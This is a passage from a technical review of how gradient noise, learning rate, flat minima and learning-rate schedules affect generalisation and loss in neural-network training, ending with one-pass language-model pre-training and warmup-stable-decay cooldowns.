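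At large α, adding noise at first increased test error. With enough training data, the error began to fall near the highest stable noise level. For each network, this improvement began at about the same relative change in the weights, whatever the size of the training set. This suggests that in these networks noise helps by moving the weights far enough for feature learning to begin. But movement can't be the whole explanation, because lowering α also makes the weights move further, and it reduced test error in cases where adding noise increased it.

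These results help explain why earlier papers disagreed, since the same increase in noise can help one network and harm another. But they don't separate the effect of noise from that of step size, because Sclocchi and colleagues varied the learning rate and kept the batch size fixed in these comparisons.

### Matching SGD with the full batch

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested whether good accuracy requires batch noise at all. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with gradients from all 50,000 images, and changed the procedure until it matched SGD:

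| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, ordinary settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a slower warmup | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| With double the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits how far the weights can move in one step. It stabilised training and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. Longer training and clipping together closed about nine-tenths of the original 20-point gap in test error, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation. But test error was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD.

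The gradient penalty closed most of the remaining gap. This is the modified loss's penalty on the squared size of batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues computed it over fixed groups of 32 images and added it to the loss explicitly. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, presumably because SGD already had the penalty's effect. The same full-batch procedure also matched or nearly matched SGD on four other image classifiers, with one small adjustment for VGG-16.

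The networks in the table were still trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered versions of each image in advance and trained on all of them at every step. This full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

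So batch noise isn't necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of noise in ordinary training, because the penalty was designed to reproduce one of the effects of noise. It supports the view that noise helps partly by discouraging large batch gradients, and that a deterministic term can do the same. The experiment required ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, not counting the computation for the penalty.

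In these runs, doubling the learning rate raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points with the penalty but lowered it by 0.1 points without it. The penalty's coefficient was a quarter of the learning rate, so doubling the rate also doubled the coefficient. The improvement could therefore have come from the larger step size or the stronger penalty.

### Generalisation without gradient descent

A more radical possibility is that the network's architecture accounts for most of its ability to generalise, whatever the optimiser. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* using guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. With very small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as those trained with SGD.

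Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more space than those that don't. Bad solutions do exist, since the network in their main experiment, which had more than 10,000 weights, could fit its training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

The guess-and-check experiments were limited to two classes and 2 to 32 training examples, because the method soon becomes impractical. A random function fits 32 two-class labels with a probability of 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. The comparison also depended on matching the training loss. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length and compared only networks with similar losses. Without this matching, SGD would do much better than guess-and-check,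 because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison using SGD networks that had reached zero training error. The randomly drawn networks generalised worse than the SGD networks. They attributed the earlier agreement to the initialisation and to how Chiang and colleagues had normalised the loss. Yang et al. (2026), who describe a "high-entropy advantage", reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. They estimated how much of the weight space has each level of test performance. In many models, most of the low-loss region performed about as well as carefully tuned SGD, or better.

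Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the size of the training set explains the disagreement. They trained networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Guess-and-check would take far too long, so they used a random walk that becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited often. The correction needed to make it visit all combinations equally often gives an estimate of how many weight settings produce each one. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. But 600 images is very few, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

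Other evidence is mixed. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found that networks trained to generalise badly occupied smaller regions than normal ones, as the hypothesis predicts. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper, and that gradient descent generalises better than guess-and-check when the model is wide.

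The volume hypothesis could explain why most solutions are reasonably good, but it can't explain why changing the learning rate or batch size changes the result. Runs that differ only in these settings share the same network and data, so the volumes of good and bad solutions are the same for each run, and the differences in results must come from training.

### Changing the noise at a fixed step size

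The most direct test is to change the noise while keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed. Mori and Ueda (2020) developed a method for this in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, and found that large-batch training with the added noise generalised better than small-batch training on real datasets. The Gaussian-noise experiment by Li, Malladi and Arora, described earlier, also suggests that the noise improves test accuracy, because noise with SGD's covariance recovered nearly all the accuracy that full-batch training lost at the same learning rate.

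The form of the noise matters. When Geiping and colleagues added simple noise to their 300-step full-batch run, one kind lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 61.4% and another raised it to 79.3%, both far below SGD's accuracy. But with so few steps, even noise of the right form might not have had time to help.

Recent work on language models shows that the number of steps is still easy to overlook. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD fell behind Adam with large batches but could catch up, and sometimes overtake it, when given enough steps. This result concerns optimisation rather than generalisation, and language models trained in a single pass over their data raise different questions about noise.

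There is now good evidence that, for image classifiers trained over many epochs, noise can improve test accuracy at a fixed step size, and that other forms of regularisation can replace much of its effect. The separate effect of step size is less certain. Full-batch experiments show that step size changes sharpness, and Nakkiran's regression example proves that it can improve test loss without noise. But the experiments on realistic networks have not measured how much of the benefit of a high learning rate would remain if the noise stayed the same.

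## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Higher learning rates often lead to flatter minima, although Xu and colleagues showed that SGD can also drift towards sharper ones when label noise is unequal. Flatness can explain better test accuracy only if flatness itself improves generalisation, which it provably does in some settings. But across large collections of trained networks, sharpness predicts test error poorly, and part of what it measures has no effect on a network's predictions.

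### Why flatness might help

The oldest argument that flatter minima generalise better is based on how precisely the weights must be specified. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space with nearly constant error. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) summarises the argument that weights in such a region need only a short description because they don't have to be exact, and that a network with a short description is less likely to overfit.

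If we accept an increase of ε in the loss, the weights can be off by √(2ε/λ) along a direction with curvature λ. Dividing λ by 100 makes this tolerance ten times as wide, so the weights' position along that direction takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits to specify. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits. If b is small compared with the number of training examples, it is very unlikely that any of these networks would fit the examples well and still do badly on new data.

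PAC-Bayes bounds turn this idea into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution P over weights, such as a broad Gaussian around the initial weights. After training, choose another distribution Q, centred on the trained weights and as wide as the noise they can tolerate. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small term that grows with ln n:

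average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures the information needed to get from P to Q. At a flat minimum, Q can be wide without raising the training loss much, and a wider Q is closer to P.

If we ignore the δ term and the distance the weights have moved, the square root for a network with 10,000 weights and 50,000 training examples is 0.64 when Q is a hundredth as wide as P. It falls to 0.43 when the minimum is flat enough for Q to be a tenth as wide. With a million weights, it would be 4.3 even at the flatter minimum, which is too large to be a useful bound on a loss that can't exceed 1. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) note in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that almost all existing bounds have this problem on current deep-learning tasks. An upper bound also can't show that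 sharp minima generalise badly.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved a more direct link for small networks. They considered two-layer ReLU networks with a single input, fitted to noisy labels by full-batch gradient descent at a constant rate η. Such a network computes a piecewise-linear curve. At a stable minimum, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, and they showed that this also limits a weighted sum of the changes in the curve's slope. The limit is

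1/η − 1/2,

plus a term that depends on the label noise and the network's error. The main part is 99.5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and only 1.5 at 0.5. This fits the demonstration in Wu and colleagues' tutorial, where the fitted curve had fewer straight pieces as the rate rose over the same range.

A curve that passes through every noisy label has to keep changing slope, so no flat minimum can fit the noise exactly. With n training examples, gradient descent can settle on such a fit only if the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many hidden units the network has. If training brings the loss below the variance of the label noise, the squared error relative to the true curve shrinks roughly as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate. Ten times as many examples then cut the error by a factor of about six. In simulations, too high a learning rate made the fitted curve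 too simple to follow the true one.

The theorem holds because low curvature forces this kind of network to compute a simple function. It covers only networks with a single input variable, and only the interior of the data's range. Qiao and colleagues also did not prove that gradient descent reaches a minimum with a loss low enough for the theorem to apply.

### The rescaling objection

On the toy loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their sharpness is 2 and 100 respectively. Dinh and colleagues showed that ReLU networks also have minima that compute the same function but differ in sharpness. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next by α leaves every prediction unchanged. The curvature falls by a factor of α² along the first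 layer's weights and rises by the same factor along the next layer's. On the toy loss with α = 10, the two curvatures change from 1 each to 0.01 and 100.

Every minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has equivalents whose largest eigenvalue and trace are arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so ignoring a few steep directions does not solve the problem. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum does not solve it either, because that volume is always infinite in these networks. On the toy loss, the low-loss strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1 narrows as w₁ grows, but so slowly that its total area is infinite.

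Rescaling can make any good minimum sharp, but it can't make a bad one arbitrarily flat. On the toy loss, sharpness never falls below 2. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't contradict the theorem for small ReLU networks, in which low sharpness guarantees a simple curve but sharp minima can also give simple curves. Weight normalisation removes this lower limit. It writes a weight vector as a length times the direction of another vector v, so lengthening v leaves the network unchanged while making the loss arbitrarily flat with respect to v.

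Rescaling also matters in practice, because high learning rates can balance the weights, as they do on the toy loss. Some of the fall in sharpness at a high rate may come from this balancing, which can't affect test accuracy.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

The usual reply is to use a measure that rescaling can't change. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is how much the loss rises when each weight changes by an amount proportional to its size. For small changes, this is equivalent to multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries 0.01 and 100 become 0.01 × 10² = 1 and 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the off-diagonal entries stay at 1. The adjusted matrix is the same as at (1, 1), so both minima have an adaptive sharpness of 2, measured by the largest eigenvalue.

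In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues showed that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the main rescalings possible in residual networks and vision transformers. But it still depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging the scores lowers both the loss and its sharpness towards zero. In part of their work, they corrected for this by dividing the scores by their standard deviation.

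A more recent proposal comes from Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*. They measure curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predicted probabilities. Their measure is

Tr(G⁻¹H),

where H is the Hessian. A change of coordinates in weight space transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

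They trained a three-layer network on MNIST for 20 epochs and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30, with batches of 128 and one run per learning rate:

| Learning rate | MNIST: Fisher sharpness | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: Fisher sharpness | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,640 | 74.8% |
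| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

On MNIST, the flattest network is the most accurate and the sharpest is the least accurate, but the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 is flatter than the one trained at 0.01 and slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the flattest network is the least accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at 0.1 and conclude that the flatness measure is reliable only once training has converged. Because every run lasted a fixed number of epochs, the networks differ in how far training had progressed as well as in the minima they were approaching.

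The results also don't show that the Fisher measure improves on the ordinary trace. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the batch size on MNIST, the Fisher measure was always between 485 and 500 times the Hessian trace, so the two measures ranked the networks identically. Rescaling leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so G has a zero eigenvalue along that direction and can't be inverted, although they assume it can. In the experiments, they keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to each entry, which makes the measure only approximately invariant. Their PAC-Bayes bound has sharpness in the denominator, so it gets tighter as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what they set out to show.

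### Large comparisons of trained networks

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed predictors of the generalisation gap. For their main analysis, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in fit would not distort the comparison.

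They scored each predictor with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. They also calculated this score within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. The table gives some of the averages and, for comparison, how well the setting itself predicts generalisation.

| Predictor | Only learning rate varies | Only batch size varies | Only dropout varies | Average over all seven settings |
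|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| The setting itself | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.97 | – |

Sharpness measures did best overall, and many measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with the gap. But the last row makes the result for sharpness less impressive. If only the learning rate varies, guessing that the network with the higher rate has the smaller gap is right for about 87% of pairs, compared with 88% when using sharpness. For batch size and dropout, the setting itself predicts the gap better than sharpness does.

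A setting may also affect sharpness and the gap separately, and so make them correlate even if flatness did nothing. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much a measure helps to predict which of two networks has the smaller gap once up to two of the settings are known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed about 5% of the uncertainty, about as much as knowing the true gap with a random error of five percentage points would. So sharpness provides some information about the gap beyond what these settings provide, but the test doesn't fix all seven settings at once and can't establish that flatness causes the smaller gap.

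Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison with adaptive sharpness and more recent models. They looked for a correlation with test error, and also for the weaker pattern that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They found support for neither:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. Without the correction for output scale, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
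- They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a vision model pre-trained on images with captions, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate ones. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, flatter models did consistently worse.
- In 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error ranged from 45% to 95%.

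Some of these models had not reached near-zero training error, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the sharpness measure corrected for output scale. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even within such groups.

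Sharpness was more closely related to the learning rate. In both kinds of network, higher rates led to lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. This explains why the correlation between sharpness and test error can change sign. A high learning rate lowers sharpness both when a residual network is trained from scratch and when CLIP is fine-tuned. It often improves the residual network's accuracy, but it disrupts features CLIP has already learned that would have helped on unfamiliar images.

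The sharpness measure that best predicts generalisation also depends on the data. In a diagonal linear network with suitably standardised inputs, one version of average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (½, ½, ½, ½) by the average measure (1 against 2) but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against ½). The average measure is the better guide if the true solution is sparse, and the worst-case measure if it is dense. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a sparse problem, even the average measure had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

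### Lowering sharpness on purpose

Changing sharpness directly should be a better test than measuring it afterwards. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the loss at w with the highest loss within a distance r of w. Finding that highest point exactly is expensive, so SAM takes one step of length r uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

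w → w − η∇L(w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖).

Ahmed and colleagues note that SAM and its variants have improved accuracy across many architectures and datasets. These gains are better evidence than a correlation produced by varying the learning rate and batch size, because SAM can be compared with ordinary training while both are held fixed. They show that training a network to withstand small changes in its weights can help, but it is less clear that the flatness of the final minimum is the reason.

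For small r, the gradient SAM uses is approximately the gradient of

L + r‖∇L‖.

SAM therefore penalises steep points throughout training, much as the modified loss for a finite learning rate does. Geiping and colleagues found that penalising the size of batch gradients improved full-batch training, so some of SAM's benefit could come from its effect on the path training takes. SAM's objective also depends on how the weights are scaled. On the toy loss with r = 0.1, the objective is about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so SAM would favour the first minimum although both make the same predictions.

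*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) describes earlier work by Wen and colleagues that separates the effect of SAM from that of flatness more clearly. In some two-layer ReLU networks, minima that were flat by Hessian trace failed to generalise, yet SAM still generalised well. A failure of SAM would not settle whether flatness helps either, because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, adding an explicit penalty may bring no improvement if the optimiser already has the same effect.

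### Flat minima that generalise badly

Schliserman and colleagues proved that flatness doesn't guarantee good generalisation, even for convex losses. They used a very strict definition of flatness, in which the loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

Their construction builds on an older example in which each data point is a random string of zeros and ones. The loss on a data point is ½Σzᵢwᵢ², where zᵢ is the string's i-th entry and wᵢ is the i-th weight. With ten training examples and 1,024 weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one position is zero in all ten examples. Setting that position's weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives zero training loss, but new examples have a one in that position half the time, so the average test loss is ¼.

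This minimum is flat in only one direction. It becomes flat in every direction if the loss is changed to stay at zero until the part of the weight vector that affects an example is longer than ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the bad solution is at the centre of a ball with zero training loss, but its average test loss is still about 0.2. Another solution, on the edge of a region where the loss is zero for all possible data, counts as sharp but has no test error.

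They then proved that gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss can converge to a flat minimum with a high test loss. SAM can also generalise badly in the convex setting, and in another example it converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally for convex problems of this type. These are worst cases in which the number of weights must grow exponentially with the number of training examples. The first problem also has flat solutions that generalise well. The proofs therefore rule out a general law that flat minima generalise, but they don't show how often these failures occur in real training.

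The recurrent networks that Kamber and Parhi studied are a less artificial counterexample. In a linear recurrent network, the effect of an input on later predictions depends on repeated multiplication by the same weight matrix. Training on short sequences determines this effect only for the first few time steps after the input.

Networks with 128 hidden units were trained on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps and tested on sequences of 10,000 steps. Runs at learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017, which stayed below the edge of stability, came close to the best possible predictions. Every run that reached the edge of stability failed on the long sequences, where the error either settled too high or grew without limit.

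Among the runs at the edge, higher learning rates led to matrices that could amplify the running state more at each step. This amplification compounds, so multiplying an input's influence by 1.01 at each step makes it about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. Training used the full batch, so there was no gradient noise. Kamber and Parhi conjecture, but have not proved, that minima with stronger amplification can be flatter. They proved that sharp minima exist for any amount of amplification, using a rescaling like the one in the toy loss.

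Like the CLIP results, this result concerns data that differ from the training set, so it isn't evidence about ordinary test error. Low learning rates don't always do better on such data. Kamber and Parhi note that Anil and colleagues (2022) found that high learning rates improved transformers' predictions on longer sequences.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey et al., 2025) reports two other benefits of high learning rates. The trained networks are easier to compress and rely less on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Both results are evidence that high learning rates can help, but flatness need not be the cause, since the learning rate also affects which patterns a network learns first.

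## What does the schedule do in one-pass language-model pre-training?

Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times, but large language models train on most of their text about once during pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Every batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch just before the update is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text from the same source. Training and test loss are therefore nearly equal, which leaves hardly any generalisation gap for a schedule to reduce.

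The loss also stays far above zero, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The weights never reach a surface where the model fits every example perfectly, and the gradient noise doesn't fade. A schedule can still select one region of weight space over another, since the loss isn't convex. But a lower test loss is no longer a sign of selection, because it may only mean that the schedule lowered the training loss faster.

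### Noise without a generalisation benefit

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared one-pass and multi-epoch training at several batch sizes. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the early language model GPT-2-small on web text. With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then plateaued at a higher loss than small batches. In a single pass, large batches had lower loss throughout training when compared at the same number of steps.

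A noisy run could do worse because it follows a different path, or because it follows the same path with some extra loss from the noise. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the golden path hypothesis. To test it, they enlarged the batch partway through small-batch runs. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start. On CIFAR-5m the two curves coincided, while on web text the switched run stayed a fixed number of steps behind. Shrinking the batch had the opposite effect. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also computed similar functions once the noise was equal, though their weights may still have been far apart.

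This is good evidence that batch noise has little important effect on which solution a single pass finds. Weight decay improved some of the one-pass runs, so an added preference among solutions can still help, and the result isn't true by definition. The experiments varied the batch size, so they don't test the effect of longer steps.

### The river and the valley

Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the loss has an odd shape. It falls slowly while the rate is constant, staying above the loss of a cosine run, and then drops steeply during the decay, often ending lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river along the bottom. The simplest such loss, which Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) give in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*,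 is

L(x, y) = ½γx² − y.

The river is the line x = 0, and the loss falls steadily as y grows. Each SGD step moves the weights a distance η along the river. Across the valley, gradient noise of variance σ² keeps x away from zero, and the calculation for hovering around a quadratic minimum gives a mean excess loss of

ησ² / (2(2 − ηγ)) ≈ ησ²/4.

Speed and excess loss are therefore both roughly proportional to η. The table gives the mean loss under three schedules for γ = 10 and σ² = 4,000, with each run starting on the river at y = 0.

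| Schedule | Loss after 800 steps | Loss after 1,000 steps | Part of the final loss due to bouncing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 throughout | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 for 800 steps, then 0.001 | 2.5 | −7.0 | 1.2 |

At step 800, the high-rate run has a higher loss even though it has travelled ten times as far. Decaying the learning rate then removes most of the bouncing, which lowers the loss and reveals the progress the run had already made.

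This loss is convex and has only one river, so the schedule determines only how far the weights get. A run at 0.001 would reach the same place in about 8,200 steps. The general theory of Wen and colleagues allows the river to curve, but it still assumes that the region where training takes place has a single river, and that one direction is much flatter than all the others and turns slowly. Under these conditions, they prove that SGD follows the river while bouncing between the hillsides, and that decaying the learning rate brings it close to the river. The theory explains the success of WSD without any choice between minima, although people often cite the river valley as a fact about which minimum a schedule finds.

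Wen and colleagues suggest that uncertain tokens create the valley's steep sides and predictable tokens create the river. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of them. The curvature is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. They found that a toy model that predicts each token from the one before mainly learned the predictable tokens while the learning rate was constant, and improved on the uncertain ones during the decay.

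They also looked for the valley in real models by computing the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss dipped in the middle, while from the start to the end of the decay it fell smoothly. Both results fit the valley picture, but they are weak evidence for anything more specific than noise in a locally convex region. On the toy loss, the midpoint between two independent positions across the valley has, on average, half the loss caused by bouncing, whether or not there is a river.

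To continue a WSD run, people normally go back to the checkpoint before the decay. Wen and colleagues instead raised the learning rate again from the decayed weights, since the decay also makes some progress along the river. In models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, this gave a lower validation loss than going back, for the same amount of computation. If the decay had locked the models into poor regions, restarting from the decayed weights should have given a worse result.

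### What changes with Adam

These language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which handles weight decay separately, so the SGD formula doesn't apply directly. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same hovering problem for sign descent, which moves each weight by η against the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to sign descent when its running averages have no memory. The excess loss in each valley direction is about 0.31ησ, which is still proportional to the learning rate but grows with σ instead of σ².

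They tested the proportionality on GPT-2-small with 7,000 steps at a rate of 0.0006 and a 1,000-step decay to various final rates. For the higher final rates, the validation loss was close to

3.145 + 110 × final rate.

Stopping the decay at 0.0002 instead of 0.0006 lowered the loss by about 0.044. The loss was lowest with a final rate of about 0.00005. With smaller final rates, the rate fell too quickly for the bouncing to die down. From the slope, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 5 million of the model's 124 million directions belong to the steep valley. If so, the theorems simplify drastically by treating the river as one-dimensional.

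Momentum, which Adam also uses, raises the highest usable learning rate. Lu and colleagues proved that, in a river valley, averaging past gradients with momentum β multiplies this limit by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.9. When the river is very flat and nearly straight, momentum hardly changes the speed along it at a given rate, so most of the benefit comes from the higher rate. Experiments on small language models showed the predicted relationship under SGD with momentum and a similar trend under Adam.

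### Curvature rises as the rate falls

In real models, curvature changes during the cooldown, whereas γ is constant in the toy loss. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. In both, the largest Hessian eigenvalue increased during the cooldown. Curvature was also higher along the main direction of movement just after the cooldown began than along the main direction just before it. This fits the idea that smaller steps let the weights descend slopes they had previously bounced across.

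With Adam, stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which accounts for the different step size Adam gives each weight. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked this matrix's largest eigenvalue in GPT-style models trained with WSD. The eigenvalue fell during warmup, stayed near the stability threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again during the decay.

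This eigenvalue takes too much computation to find in large models, so they introduced critical sharpness. It equals 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step in the current update direction would raise the loss. Finding that rate takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of its 4 trillion tokens of pre-training and a further 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage on more carefully selected text. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time, so these measurements alone can't separate the effect of the decay from that of longer training. The WSD runs do separate the two, because their curvature stayed level until the decay began.

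In these results, curvature is low during the constant phase but rises during the decay. This rules out, for language models, the simple flat-minimum account in which a high learning rate finds a flat region and the decay only moves the model to the bottom of it. Some difference between schedules could remain after the decay, but detecting it would require comparing decayed models with each other.

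### How the rate comes down

The shape of the cooldown affects the final loss too. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the next 6,600 with differently shaped cooldowns. For each shape, they repeated the cooldown with the same data in different orders and averaged the weights of the resulting models. This let them split the final loss into variance and bias. The variance is how much the individual models' mean loss exceeds the averaged model's loss. The bias is how much the averaged model's loss exceeds that of a reference model trained for longer.

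Keeping the rate high for most of the cooldown gave low bias and high variance, and cutting it early gave the reverse. In river-valley terms, bias is the distance left to travel along the river, and variance is bouncing between the valley walls. Two shapes came close to the lowest sum of bias and variance. One keeps the rate proportional to 1 − √s, where s is the completed fraction of the cooldown. The other immediately cuts the rate to 70% of its previous value and then lowers it linearly. The two curves look alike, so the square root itself has no special importance.

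Liu and colleagues derived a similar shape from the valley alone. To reduce the bouncing as fast as possible in one direction of curvature a, SGD should halve the rate immediately and then lower it as

(η/2) / (1 + t/t₀), with t₀ = 2/(aη).

Flatter directions need a slower decay, so no single value of t₀ suits a whole network.

Other settings mattered about as much as the cooldown's shape. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Dremov and colleagues found that when both averages covered more past steps during the cooldown, the worst shape performed nearly as well as the best shape did at the usual settings. A small difference between two schedules may therefore depend on how well the optimiser's other settings suit each one.

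Averaging the models from different data orders lowered the loss, which suggests that they had ended in one roughly convex region instead of separate valleys. But averaging could not replace progress along the river. Averaging the models from four cooldowns on separate portions of data gave a worse result than one longer run on all of that data.

Dremov and colleagues also plotted the loss around the model in two directions, one from the weights at the start of the cooldown to the final weights and the other along ten optimiser steps. The plots show a valley at the start of the cooldown and only a basin at the end. They help to picture the process, but the loss is expected to fall along the first direction because that direction was chosen to lead to the final model.

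### Deeper basins or less bouncing?

Zhou and colleagues propose that late training does select between basins. In their theorem, training has gone on long enough to forget its starting point. The probability of finding the weights in a basin with minimum loss L* and Hessian H is then proportional to

exp(−L*/τ) / √det H,

where τ is proportional to η/B. Suppose one basin is deeper by 0.01 and the other is flatter, with a determinant 100 times smaller. At τ = 0.01, the flatter basin is 3.7 times as likely. At τ = 0.001, the deeper one is about 2,200 times as likely. Lowering the rate or enlarging the batch would thus trade flatness for depth.

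That would be selection in the full sense, but the theorem, like the earlier accounts of barrier crossing, applies only if there are separate basins and enough time to move between them.

In the experiments, a 170-million-parameter model ended in a wider region when trained with small batches than with large ones, judged by how slowly the loss rose in a random direction. Large batches gave a lower loss. Both measurements came from models still training at a constant learning rate, so the width may reflect the gradient noise at that moment, as the curvature in WSD runs reflects the current learning rate.

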